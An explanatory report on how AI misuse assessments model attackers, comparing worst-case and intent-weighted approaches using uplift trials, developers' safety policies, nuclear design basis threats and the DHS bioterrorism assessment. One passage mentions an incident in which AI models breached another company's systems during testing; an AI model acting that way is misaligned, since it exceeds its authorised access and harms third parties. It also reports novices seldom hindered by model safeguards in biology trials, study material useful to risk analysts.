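# Should AI misuse assessments assume a fully determined attacker or weight attackers by how common harmful intent is?

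## Threat actors, skill tiers and the place of motivation

AI misuse assessment estimates how far an AI system could help someone cause serious harm on purpose. Developers do this before they release a new model, and government institutes and outside researchers do it too. Most of the attention goes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to offensive cyber capabilities. Nearly all the safety policies that AI developers have published set triggers for both areas, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

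Misuse has a fairly settled meaning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defines it as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. The paper distinguishes misuse from mistakes, where nobody intends harm, and from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Because misuse by definition involves a person who intends harm, anyone who assesses it has to assume something about how common such people are and how hard they will try.

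Those assumptions belong in a threat model, which describes who might misuse a system, what they would do with it and how harm would follow. In its guidance on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises firms to write the assumptions down, including the skills and resources an attack requires and the adversary intentions they are considering. The model centres on the threat actor, which is any person or group that might use an AI system to cause serious harm.

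Threat actors differ widely in ability, so assessors sort them into skill tiers, classes of people with similar training and resources. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a quantitative model from the research organisation GovAI, uses three tiers: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, and everyone else. Education is a convenient way to divide people because statistics on it exist. Righetti notes that one could instead divide them by wealth or by "agenticness", roughly a person's readiness to act.

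Uplift is how much more successful an actor is with an AI system than without it. The most direct way to measure it is a trial that gives one group of people the AI system, restricts a similar group to ordinary tools, and compares the results. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. Because the organisers of such a trial recruit the participants and set the task, the results show what people of a certain background can do when asked, but not how many would attempt the task on their own initiative.

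Developers tie uplift to action through capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability at which they commit to added safeguards, such as stricter refusals or checks on who may use the model. Righetti proposes one for biology that would be met if, in a trial, access to AI let ten percentage points more science graduates complete a set laboratory task within three months. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), written at the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues object that such thresholds measure only a source of risk, and that expected harm also depends on how threat actors behave.

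### From the chance of success to expected harm

The calculation that Murray and colleagues have in mind is standard in risk management. Risk is the frequency with which someone starts on a harmful course, times the probability that the course runs to its end, times the harm that results. Applied to skill tiers, it becomes:

**Expected yearly harm = the sum over all tiers of (people in the tier × intent rate × conditional success rate × harm per success)**

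The intent rate, which Righetti calls the radicalization rate, is the yearly number of attempts per million people in a tier. The conditional success rate is the share of those attempts that would succeed. Published models divide these terms further. Righetti splits success into a laboratory part and an operational part, and adds the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. Murray and colleagues, who developed their method on cyberattacks, count actors and attempts per actor separately, which makes sense where one criminal group may strike many times in a year.

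To illustrate each term with invented figures, suppose there are only two skill tiers, every successful attack kills 1,000 people, and a new AI model raises the chance of success in both tiers.

| | Specialist PhDs | Science graduates |
|---|---|---|
| People in the tier | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Intent rate (attempts per million people per year) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Attempts per year | 0.05 | 0.5 |
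| Conditional success rate without AI | 20% | 1% |
| Conditional success rate with AI | 30% | 11% |
| Expected deaths per year without AI | 10 | 5 |
| Expected deaths per year with AI | 15 | 55 |

An assessor who uses a worst-case profile reports only the two rows on conditional success. The profile assumes worst-case motivation, meaning that the actor at a given skill tier wants the harm and will spend whatever effort that tier allows. The assessor therefore does not consider how many people would try, and finds that AI adds ten percentage points to the chance of success in each tier.

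An assessor who uses an intent-conditioned profile weights each tier by how many people in it would make an attempt. The same ten points then amount to 5 extra expected deaths a year among the specialists and 50 among the graduates, because graduates, though individually much less likely to try, are a hundred times as numerous. This calculation requires an estimate of the intent rate, and the result is proportional to that estimate. If the graduates' intent rate were a tenth of the figure in the table, the extra expected deaths from their tier would fall to 5 a year, the same as for the specialists. If it were ten times the figure in the table, they would rise to 500. The worst-case finding would be the same in all three cases.

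A worst-case profile gives the chance that an attack would work if someone with a certain level of training attempted it. It doesn't predict how many people will try. In the example, 11% of ten million graduates, or 1.1 million people, could succeed with AI's help if they tried, but only one is expected to try every two years. A developer who adds safeguards because of the 11% has still made a judgment about the intent rate, even if nobody writes it down, because the figure matters only if enough graduates might try.

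The terms in the formula are also less independent than they look. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try, so an AI system that makes success easier could also raise the intent rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports something similar in the cyber models that accompany the SaferAI method. AI raises the estimated risk in seven of its nine attack scenarios, and no single factor (number of actors, attempts, chance of success or damage per attack) drives the increase. The numbers are tentative, and the paper advises against basing decisions on them. But if the pattern holds, a measure of success per attempt captures only part of AI's effect on cybercrime.

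### Wanting harm and persisting

Descriptions of the attacker often use the word "determined". Zhang's collection of wording from developers' policies, for example, includes "even a determined actor", from the technology company G42. The word conflates wanting mass harm with persistence, meaning how long an actor keeps trying before giving up. An assessment needs to separate the two, because a person may sincerely want to kill thousands but abandon the project after six discouraging weeks, while a criminal gang with no wish to hurt anyone may spend a year working its way into a hospital's network because it expects to be paid.

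In the formula, wanting harm bears on the intent rate and persistence bears on the conditional success rate. Righetti draws the line in this way: a person counts towards the intent rate if he or she has the goal and puts in roughly a month of effort, and a separate estimate of perseverance then feeds into the chance of success. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, make the same separation in mathematical form. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, for an AI assistant that novices might try to misuse. An attempt begins, on their definition, once a novice has spent more than two weeks on it. Yearly risk is then

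R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how attempts are distributed by the time invested. The number a does the work of "people in the tier × intent rate". The integral is the conditional success rate, an average over people who give up early and people who do not. Clymer and colleagues apply the word uplift to the resulting difference in yearly harm, with and without the AI system, where uplift trials apply it to the difference in success.

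A two-week minimum for what counts as an attempt includes more attempts than a one-month minimum, and the additional ones are the least likely to succeed. Multiplying the number of attempts by their success rate gives the right result under either minimum, as long as the assessor uses the same minimum for both figures. Combining a count that includes shorter attempts with a success rate drawn only from long, serious efforts would overstate the harm.

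The graduates in the invented example show how assuming maximum persistence can distort an assessment. Suppose that, without AI, nine in ten of their attempts end within three months and never succeed, while the other tenth last a year and succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is the 1% in the table, but a worst-case assessor considers only the year-long attempts and reports 10%. Now suppose that AI raises the success rate to 10% for short attempts and 20% for long ones, which gives the table's average of 11%. The worst-case assessor sees the success rate double, but across all attempts it rises elevenfold, because most of the gain comes from the short attempts that previously always failed. Assuming full persistence therefore overstates how often attempts succeed and, at least in a case like this one, understates the relative increase due to AI. Assuming full desire, by contrast,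 removes the intent rate from the calculation.

Zhang's taxonomy, which aims to give developers a common way to describe threat actors, includes a measure close to persistence but leaves out motive. It rates an actor on technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Time horizon is the measure close to persistence, and its five grades run from under 24 hours to more than six months. Motive has no row because Zhang set out to classify the capacities that would help an adversary. One worked profile describes a graduate researcher in microbiology who is ideologically committed to the attack, but the coded version records a time horizon of one to six months and not the commitment. Another describes a five-member criminal group that wants money and will spend less than a week. The omission matters little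 for the taxonomy's purpose, which is to help developers choose test participants and decide how long to give them. But readers can't estimate from a completed profile how many such people to expect.

### What the choice turns on

The case for assuming full motivation begins with conservatism, which means preferring to overstate danger when understating it could be catastrophic. Shah and colleagues apply this reasoning to effort. A bad actor may put in much more effort than a developer's own testers, so the testers' failure to extract dangerous help from a model does not prove that an outsider would fail. Shah and colleagues therefore give the testers extra advantages to compensate. It remains open whether caution about how hard one attacker will work also justifies treating the number of attackers as irrelevant.

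Harmful intent is harder to measure than skill. A laboratory can recruit science graduates and time them at a task, but it cannot recruit a sample of people who want mass death. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same trade-off between types of threshold. Risk thresholds directly measure what people care about but are hard to implement reliably, while capability thresholds are less direct but easier to apply. Murray and colleagues think structured expert judgement can fill much of the gap, provided the estimates include honest uncertainty ranges.

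Both must be weighed against the danger of over-restriction, meaning safeguards that do more harm to legitimate users than they prevent. Refusals, account bans and identity checks also affect working biologists, and security engineers who look for the same software flaws as attackers in order to fix them. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can become so conservative that they risk "crying wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. In the invented example, a safeguard that cancelled the graduates' uplift would save 5, 50 or 500 lives a year depending on the intent rate, while the burden on everyone else would be the same at every rate.

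Assessors usually estimate an intent rate from expert judgement and a reference class, which is a set of past events (earlier terrorist plots, for instance) used to estimate how often a rarer or new event will occur. Righetti grades the public evidence on each term of the bioterrorism model, rating it high for the number of people in each skill tier and low for the intent rate. Experts disagree about the intent rate, and national security agencies may hold private data on it. A developer without access to such data might assume full motivation because it has no better number. How far that justifies the assumption depends on how closely anyone can estimate the intent rate, and on whether an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten would still change which safeguards a developer should adopt.

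## How current AI misuse assessments assume a determined attacker

Few assessments explicitly assume a fully determined attacker. The assumption usually follows from how the work is organised. A developer's policy defines an actor by training and resources, evaluators choose tests and participants to match, and the developer compares the result with a capability threshold. A team can complete these steps competently without asking how many such actors would make an attempt.

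The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise advises companies assessing cyber risk to begin with worst-case scenarios, drawing on expert surveys, workshops and past attacks such as NotPetya. It then advises them to describe each scenario in detail, specifying the threat actor, vulnerabilities, attack techniques and estimated impact. The list does not include how often anyone would attempt such an attack.

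### The attacker in developers' policies

For the taxonomy described earlier, Zhang quoted the passages that describe threat actors in twelve developers' safety policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The work is a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, so its arguments carry less weight than those of a peer-reviewed study, but anyone can check the quotations using the page references.

Most of the passages describe the actor's skill or resources. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", and Microsoft's separates people with relevant doctorates from people with a general science education. The most specific policy, from the AI developer Magic, describes a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure after spending three months and $1 million on computing. This is almost a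 conditional success rate stated in words, because it fixes the actor's skill, money, effort and desire in advance. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor at all.

Motive appears only in labels such as "malicious", "terrorists" or G42's "even a determined actor", and each label describes someone who has already decided to cause harm. None of the passages estimates how many such people there are or how likely one of them is to act. However, Zhang collected only descriptions of actors, so the survey would miss any remark about likelihood elsewhere in a policy.

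The table gives the wording used by four of the largest developers. Anthropic's wording comes from the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, and the other three developers' wording comes from Zhang's survey.

| Developer and policy | Chemical and biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds"; for novel weapons, "a well-resourced team" | No cyber threshold |
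| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2.0 (April 2026) | "low and moderate skill actors"; "high-skilled actors" | No attacker described, only a comparison with "human expert teams" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | "'novice' actors"; "an expert"; "terrorists" | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |

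Meta comes closest of the four to stating the assumption openly, since it aims to "model competent, incentivized adversaries". OpenAI's framework calls for tests that draw out roughly as much from a model as the more successful of the "threat actors attempting to misuse the model" could be expected to. Both assume people who are already trying to misuse the model. The Google DeepMind passages do include a judgement of likelihood, but it concerns theft. Google DeepMind considers the actors who would gain most from help with such weapons unlikely to be able to steal the model as an organised cybercrime group might.

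OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level of cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI still cited the framework when it classified Astra in September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to a standard that includes the likelihood of an attempt. Its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon is of the usual kind, met if an AI system could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one. Under the broader recommendation attached to that threshold, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Read literally, this covers the intent rate too,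 because a person can become more likely to cause harm by becoming more likely to try or more likely to succeed. The policy does not develop this point, and the measures it suggests (restrictions on the model's behaviour, quick detection of misuse, precautions against theft) mostly reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Anthropic also applies a rough filter for plausibility. In a footnote, it gives the example of a "well-resourced team" with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and explains that it is focusing on teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". This filter excludes implausible attackers, but it does not distinguish between a kind of team that might appear once a decade and one that might appear once a century.

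Zhang has a different complaint, that policy wording is vague about capacity. Readers can't tell what makes someone an expert, or where "low skill" ends and "medium skill" begins. The taxonomy's capacity grades are meant to fix this, and Zhang based several of them on records of real attackers. The financial grades draw on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Such records contain some information about how often each kind of attacker appears, but a completed profile leaves this out. A group with $10 million gets a column in the grid, just as the far more common attacker with a few thousand dollars does.

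Time horizon, the attribute closest to persistence, has a related weakness. Its grades are based on how long past terrorists spent planning and how long intruders stayed inside computer networks, so the data come from people who had already begun planning or carrying out an attack.

### How tests supply the motivation

An attacker profile affects an assessment by shaping the test that evaluators design. For the ideologically committed microbiologist in one worked example, Zhang suggests giving planning tasks to PhDs or postdoctoral researchers. The participants' expertise stands in for the attacker's, but nothing in the test represents the attacker's ideology, since participants do the tasks because they were asked to.

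Automated tests have no human participant to motivate. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, the evaluator submits 322 questions about laboratory problems to a model. But the evaluator still in effect chooses how persistent the attacker is by setting the number of tries or, often in cyber tests, the computing budget. Zhang asks whether success within five tries or within a hundred better matches the time and money an actor would have. The UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed more often on cyber tasks when they have larger computing budgets, which led Zhang to conclude that earlier evaluations, run with smaller budgets, had underestimated AI-assisted attackers.

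Trials with human participants have to motivate effort in some other way, usually by paying wages. Two trials published in 2026 show how much the method matters.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. They advertised around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events, for adults with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and to leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received goals without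 instructions and could retry as often as they liked.

The main measure was completion of three stages, cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together model the work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, so the result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. There were hints of a benefit on other measures. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task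 by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Dropout was fairly low, and the main results include the 25 of 153 participants who left early or missed too many sessions. The published counts imply that 4 of those 25 succeeded at cell culture, compared with 91 of the 128 who kept attending. Some may have left because the work was going badly, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone. Among those who kept attending, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. An assessor who assumes worst-case motivation has reason to prefer these figures, while one who wants the average over all attempts would include the dropouts.

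The full programme came to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, which is close to the minimum that Righetti's bioterrorism model counts as an attempt. Unlike the participants, real attackers would have no wage to keep them coming, would have to fear arrest, and would need to find their own materials and set up a laboratory, steps the trial left out. But they could also study at home, which the trial forbade, get help from other people, and continue after eight weeks. The 5.2% therefore describes a paid attempt of fixed length at part of the work. It is neither the worst case nor the average one, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk.

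Even if the trial had reproduced an attacker's situation exactly, estimating how often attacks would succeed across a population would also require the number of attempts, which the trial did not measure. If about 6% of attempts complete the three stages, ten attempts a year would produce a success roughly every twenty months, while one attempt a decade would produce one roughly every 170 years.

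The other trial is the question-answering study mentioned earlier, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Zhang (not the Zhang of the taxonomy), Knight and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy. These participants answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience mostly did one longer task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The paper's main text gives no dropout figure.

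Here, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds, not of these percentages. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, ahead of experts with internet access, who scored 22.2%. The tasks were all on a computer, which probably explains much of the contrast with the laboratory trial.

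Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no reward for performance. The researchers mention this as a reason to trust that nobody cheated, but it also means participants gained nothing by working hard. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the participants were leaving useful assistance unused, and a more committed person might have got more out of the same models.

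Participants' weak motivation makes one trial's results more worrying and the other's less reassuring. If salaried staff with no particular stake in the outcome improve this much in a few hours, a person who badly wants the answers should be able to do at least as well. Nearly 90% of participants with AI reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards, which is more worrying for the same reason. In the laboratory trial, AI had no clear effect on completion, but people with a stronger motive might have succeeded. Assuming worst-case motivation is therefore most useful when a developer wants to show that a model is *not* dangerous, because failure by weakly motivated participants is only weak evidence of safety.

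Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI conclude that a growing pool of people could obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. They argue that governments and developers must either show that AI models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards. Their evidence supports the claim about the pool, at least for knowledge, though both trials used 2025 models that developers have since replaced. But their recommendation would be the same however many people in the pool wanted to do harm.

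### The case for tests that leave intent out

This kind of test has strong practical advantages. A developer can set the participants, time limit and passing score before a new model exists, run the test when the model arrives, and repeat it on the next one. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance, and the people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. Another team with a suitable laboratory could repeat the trial with newer models. None of this requires intelligence files or a security clearance, and outsiders can check the work.

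The conditional success rate is also hard to estimate, as the same trial shows. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core stages. A separate panel of subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the panel's forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. This is a reason for caution about expert estimates of the intent rate, since these experts were forecasting an ordinary experiment in a field they knew. The experiment corrected their forecasts, but no comparable experiment can correct a forecast of how many people will attempt mass murder. That is a good reason for an assessor who must defend a number in public to prefer the conditional success rate.

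Zhang points out that results depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they receive, which limits repeatability. Two laboratories may appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. Recording a full capacity profile would help, and is probably the best use of the taxonomy.

### From a test result to a statement about risk

Developers report their test results in system cards, which are documents published alongside a new model. They usually judge how dangerous the model is by comparing what people or models achieved in the tests with a capability threshold. The number of likely attackers plays no visible part in this procedure.

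Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is an example from biology. In its own trials, Anthropic found that the model gave novices notable help with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that this finding contributed to the company's decision to place the model in a higher category, which brought stricter safeguards. They do not say how many people would otherwise have misused the model.

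By February 2026 the wording had become more tentative. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Zhang quotes, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". This still describes what the model could do for a state programme that used it. Estimating the probability of harm would also require knowing which governments want such weapons and whether they would rely on a commercial AI model to get them.

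It is hard to rule out that a model helps attackers, which makes the missing estimate of how common harmful intent is more important. If tests show that a model gives no meaningful help, the expected harm it adds is close to zero at any plausible rate of intent, and a developer can reasonably ignore that rate. But if the best available conclusion is that the model might help, the size of the risk depends on how many people would use that help.

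OpenAI took a similar approach to cyber risk. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains why the company placed the model above its Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. The announcement goes directly from this finding to the need for stronger safeguards. The finding assumes that someone has the tools and access and makes an attempt. Astra's ability to work alone also matters for motivation, because its users need less skill and patience. Less capable and less persistent people, of whom there are many more, could then succeed.

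That judgement began slowing OpenAI's work before release. The company paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20%. OpenAI was responding both to fear of human attackers and to the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had breached another company's systems during testing, so we can't infer from these measures how much delay and computing overhead it would accept to prevent misuse alone.

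Later statements from the company keep the same basis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that reviewers decide at each stage of development whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Access partly means who can use the model, so it may indirectly reflect a view about how many users would misuse it, but the description gives no figure.

Anthropic's policy now requires a more demanding assessment. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that analyses the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Absolute risk is close to the expected harm in the formula given earlier, so estimating it from trial results requires some view of how many people will try. The policy requires the report to include threat models and evidence on capabilities and safeguards,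 but not an estimate of attempts. Two readers could therefore accept every test result in a report and still disagree tenfold about the absolute risk. Where the policy calls for outside reviewers, they must judge whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, and they could fairly ask Anthropic how many attempts it assumed.

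## Precedents in nuclear security and terrorism risk analysis

Nuclear regulators had to specify an attacker decades before AI developers did. They use a design basis threat, a description of the attacker that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The operator plans guards, barriers and alarms around that attacker. In the 2000s, the US government instead estimated how likely each kind of bioterrorism attack was and weighted the consequences by that probability. Scientists who reviewed the work objected that terrorists choose their plans after looking at the defences, so relying on probabilities estimated beforehand can put protection in the wrong place.

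### The attacker a nuclear site must defeat

The American design basis threat has been in federal regulations since 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, the design basis threat describes potential adversaries in general terms, and companies with a nuclear licence must be able to defend against them "with high assurance".

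The rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations at 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*. It covers sabotage that would release radiation and theft of the most sensitive nuclear material. For both, it assumes "a determined violent external assault" by one or more groups, through one or more entrances. The attackers are well trained and dedicated, "willing to kill or be killed", and know which equipment to target. They have automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from someone inside the plant. Further clauses add internal threats, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattack.

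The rule legally requires operators to assume worst-case motivation. G42's AI policy also uses the word "determined", but here the regulators explain part of what they mean by it, which is that the attackers are willing to die. The rule includes no estimate of how often such a group might appear. It exempts some operators from planning for vehicle bombs based on their type of licence, not on how likely an attack is.

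Even so, the specified attacker is not the worst one imaginable. The commission's revised rule covered attacks from land, water and the internet but not from the air, as World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported. A design basis threat marks the limit of what the operator must handle, beyond which the government has the main responsibility.

### Whether the method ignores intent

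The text of the American rule does not show how regulators arrived at this attacker. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes a general procedure in its 2021 guidance, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. The guidance is not binding, and countries adapt it. Intent is considered at several stages of the procedure.

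| Stage | What the authorities do | Part played by intent |
|---|---|---|
| National threat assessment | Collect intelligence and records of past events, discard what isn't credible, describe each potential adversary | They record motives, intentions, persistence and willingness to die, and judge how likely various actions are |
| Screening by capability | Drop adversaries who could not cause unacceptable radiological consequences | None |
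| Screening by motivation | Consider dropping capable adversaries who have neither sufficient motivation nor intention | It helps decide who stays on the list |
| Grouping into types | Combine similar adversaries into a realistic attacker | It must fit the other attributes |
| Policy adjustment | Raise or lower the assumed capability | Poor intelligence is a reason to raise it |
| Tailoring to the site | Adjust for location, design and operating practices | Specific local threats can change the description |

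Suppose a country's assessment lists three groups. A protest movement wants the local reactor closed but has no means of damaging it, so it drops out at the capability stage. A smuggling gang is well armed but seems to want only money. A separatist army is equally well armed and has threatened the reactor, so it stays on the list. The gang could come off the list, but the IAEA urges caution about excluding a highly capable adversary merely because it seems to lack a motive. The authorities should ask how good their evidence is and whether the gang's motives are inconsistent with an attack on the reactor, since a gang that wants money might steal material to sell.

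The method therefore uses intent to decide which attackers to include, but not to weight them. Once the separatists are on the list, the operator must be able to stop them whether they are likely to attack once in five years or once in fifty. The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* web page describes the finished DBT as a statement of capabilities, which may be why the method seems to outsiders to leave intent out.

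There are signs of the same thing in the American rule. World Nuclear News reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added the words about being willing to kill or be killed to address possible suicide attacks. This judgement about what attackers want and will accept changed the attacker specified in the rule. The commission also says it regularly reviews the threats and revises them, when appropriate, as the threat environment changes.

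The IAEA asks for a combination of attributes that could realistically occur in one adversary, not simply a collection of the worst ones. It also allows the authorities to weigh the costs of protection against its benefits to society. It expects caution to raise the assumed capability and cost–benefit reasoning to lower it.

Nuclear security planners assume a determined attacker only after a government with access to intelligence has assessed who wants to attack and recorded its reasons for leaving anyone out. A developer who cites nuclear security as a precedent for assuming a determined attacker is therefore citing only the second step. Anthropic's filter for implausible attackers resembles the first step, but the company's policy doesn't describe a comparable threat assessment behind the filter.

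### The bioterrorism assessment and its critics

The American bioterrorism assessment quantified the attackers' choices. A 2004 presidential directive made the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responsible for assessing biological threats. A contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, did the work, and DHS completed its first assessment in January 2006.

Battelle analysed 28 biological agents using a 17-step event tree, according to the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007). An event tree is a branching diagram of possible events, with a probability on each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the likelihood of that sequence. Engineers developed the technique, a form of probabilistic risk assessment, for accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. In the bioterrorism version, some branches represented terrorists' choices,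 such as the target and the agent, and dozens of experts supplied the probabilities. The Department of Homeland Security then ranked the agents by combining probability with consequences.

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. In its interim report, the council's committee found that the work mostly followed accepted practice in fields such as reactor safety and encouraged DHS to build on it. But the committee warned that nobody had designed event trees for intelligent opponents, who respond to defences and to the early successes and failures of their own plans.

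The final report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was much harsher. The committee criticised mathematical and statistical mistakes, needlessly complicated models and the treatment of terrorist behaviour. In a journal commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), the committee's chair and four other members summarised the case and wrote that the committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk.

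Their main example was the attack of 11 September 2001. Beforehand, experts using the DHS method would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing aeroplanes. Multiplying these together and then by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But the terrorists looked for the best way to achieve their aim, rather than assigning probabilities to their own choices.

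The illustration is a weaker objection to event trees than it seems. Any single plan described in enough detail is improbable, and a tree can allow for this by adding up the probabilities of all the plans. The more serious fault is that these probabilities stay the same when defences change, even though a terrorist becomes more likely to choose another method if airports improve their security.

Parnell and colleagues recommended three kinds of model in which the analyst supplies the terrorists' aims and constraints and calculates what they would do:

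- A decision model treats the actions of both terrorists and government as decisions, and leaves only matters such as the consequences of an attack to chance.
- A three-level model has the government invest in defences, the attacker observe them and choose a response, and the government then react with what it has.
- A game-theoretic model treats the two sides as opponents and varies the consequences at random to reflect how uncertain they are.

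The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not accept all of this. In its technical response, it complained that parts of the review were "far afield" from the committee's task of reviewing methods. It attached a poll of risk and decision analysts by Ezell and von Winterfeldt, and a survey of earlier uses of probability in terrorism analysis. Publicly, DHS promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable".

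The argument then moved to the journal *Risk Analysis*, where Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended expected consequences as a first indicator of terrorism risk in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Their formula was the expected-harm calculation introduced earlier, with a single probability of attack in place of separate counts for each skill tier. They assumed that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and saw "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural or engineered systems. Two members of the council's committee tried to refute that claim.

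### How an estimated attack probability can mislead

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that a defender's estimate of how likely each attack is may not match what the attacker eventually chooses. The defender makes the estimate with the information available at the time and puts the most protection where the estimate is highest. Protecting a city against earthquakes does not change where they strike, but an attacker may observe the protection or investigate the options further, and then picks the attack that looks best given this newer information.

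In the simplest case, the attacker learns of the estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because he expects strong defences there, and the bottom two because he expects them to fail. He chooses the third, so neither of the attacks the experts ranked highest happens. If he instead trusts the experts to identify the attack that will work best, he chooses whichever they ranked first, so a random ranking would have predicted his choice equally well.

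The argument also holds when the estimates are secret. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, but not both. Without any defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

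On these figures, the attacker should prefer B, so the defender predicts B and protects heavily against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance he learns that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he falls back on A. Protecting only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The table gives the expected deaths under each defence, calculated from the same figures. In the last column, the attacker can investigate both plans. He attacks only if at least one will work, and chooses A if both will.

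| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Can investigate B | Can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect heavily against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

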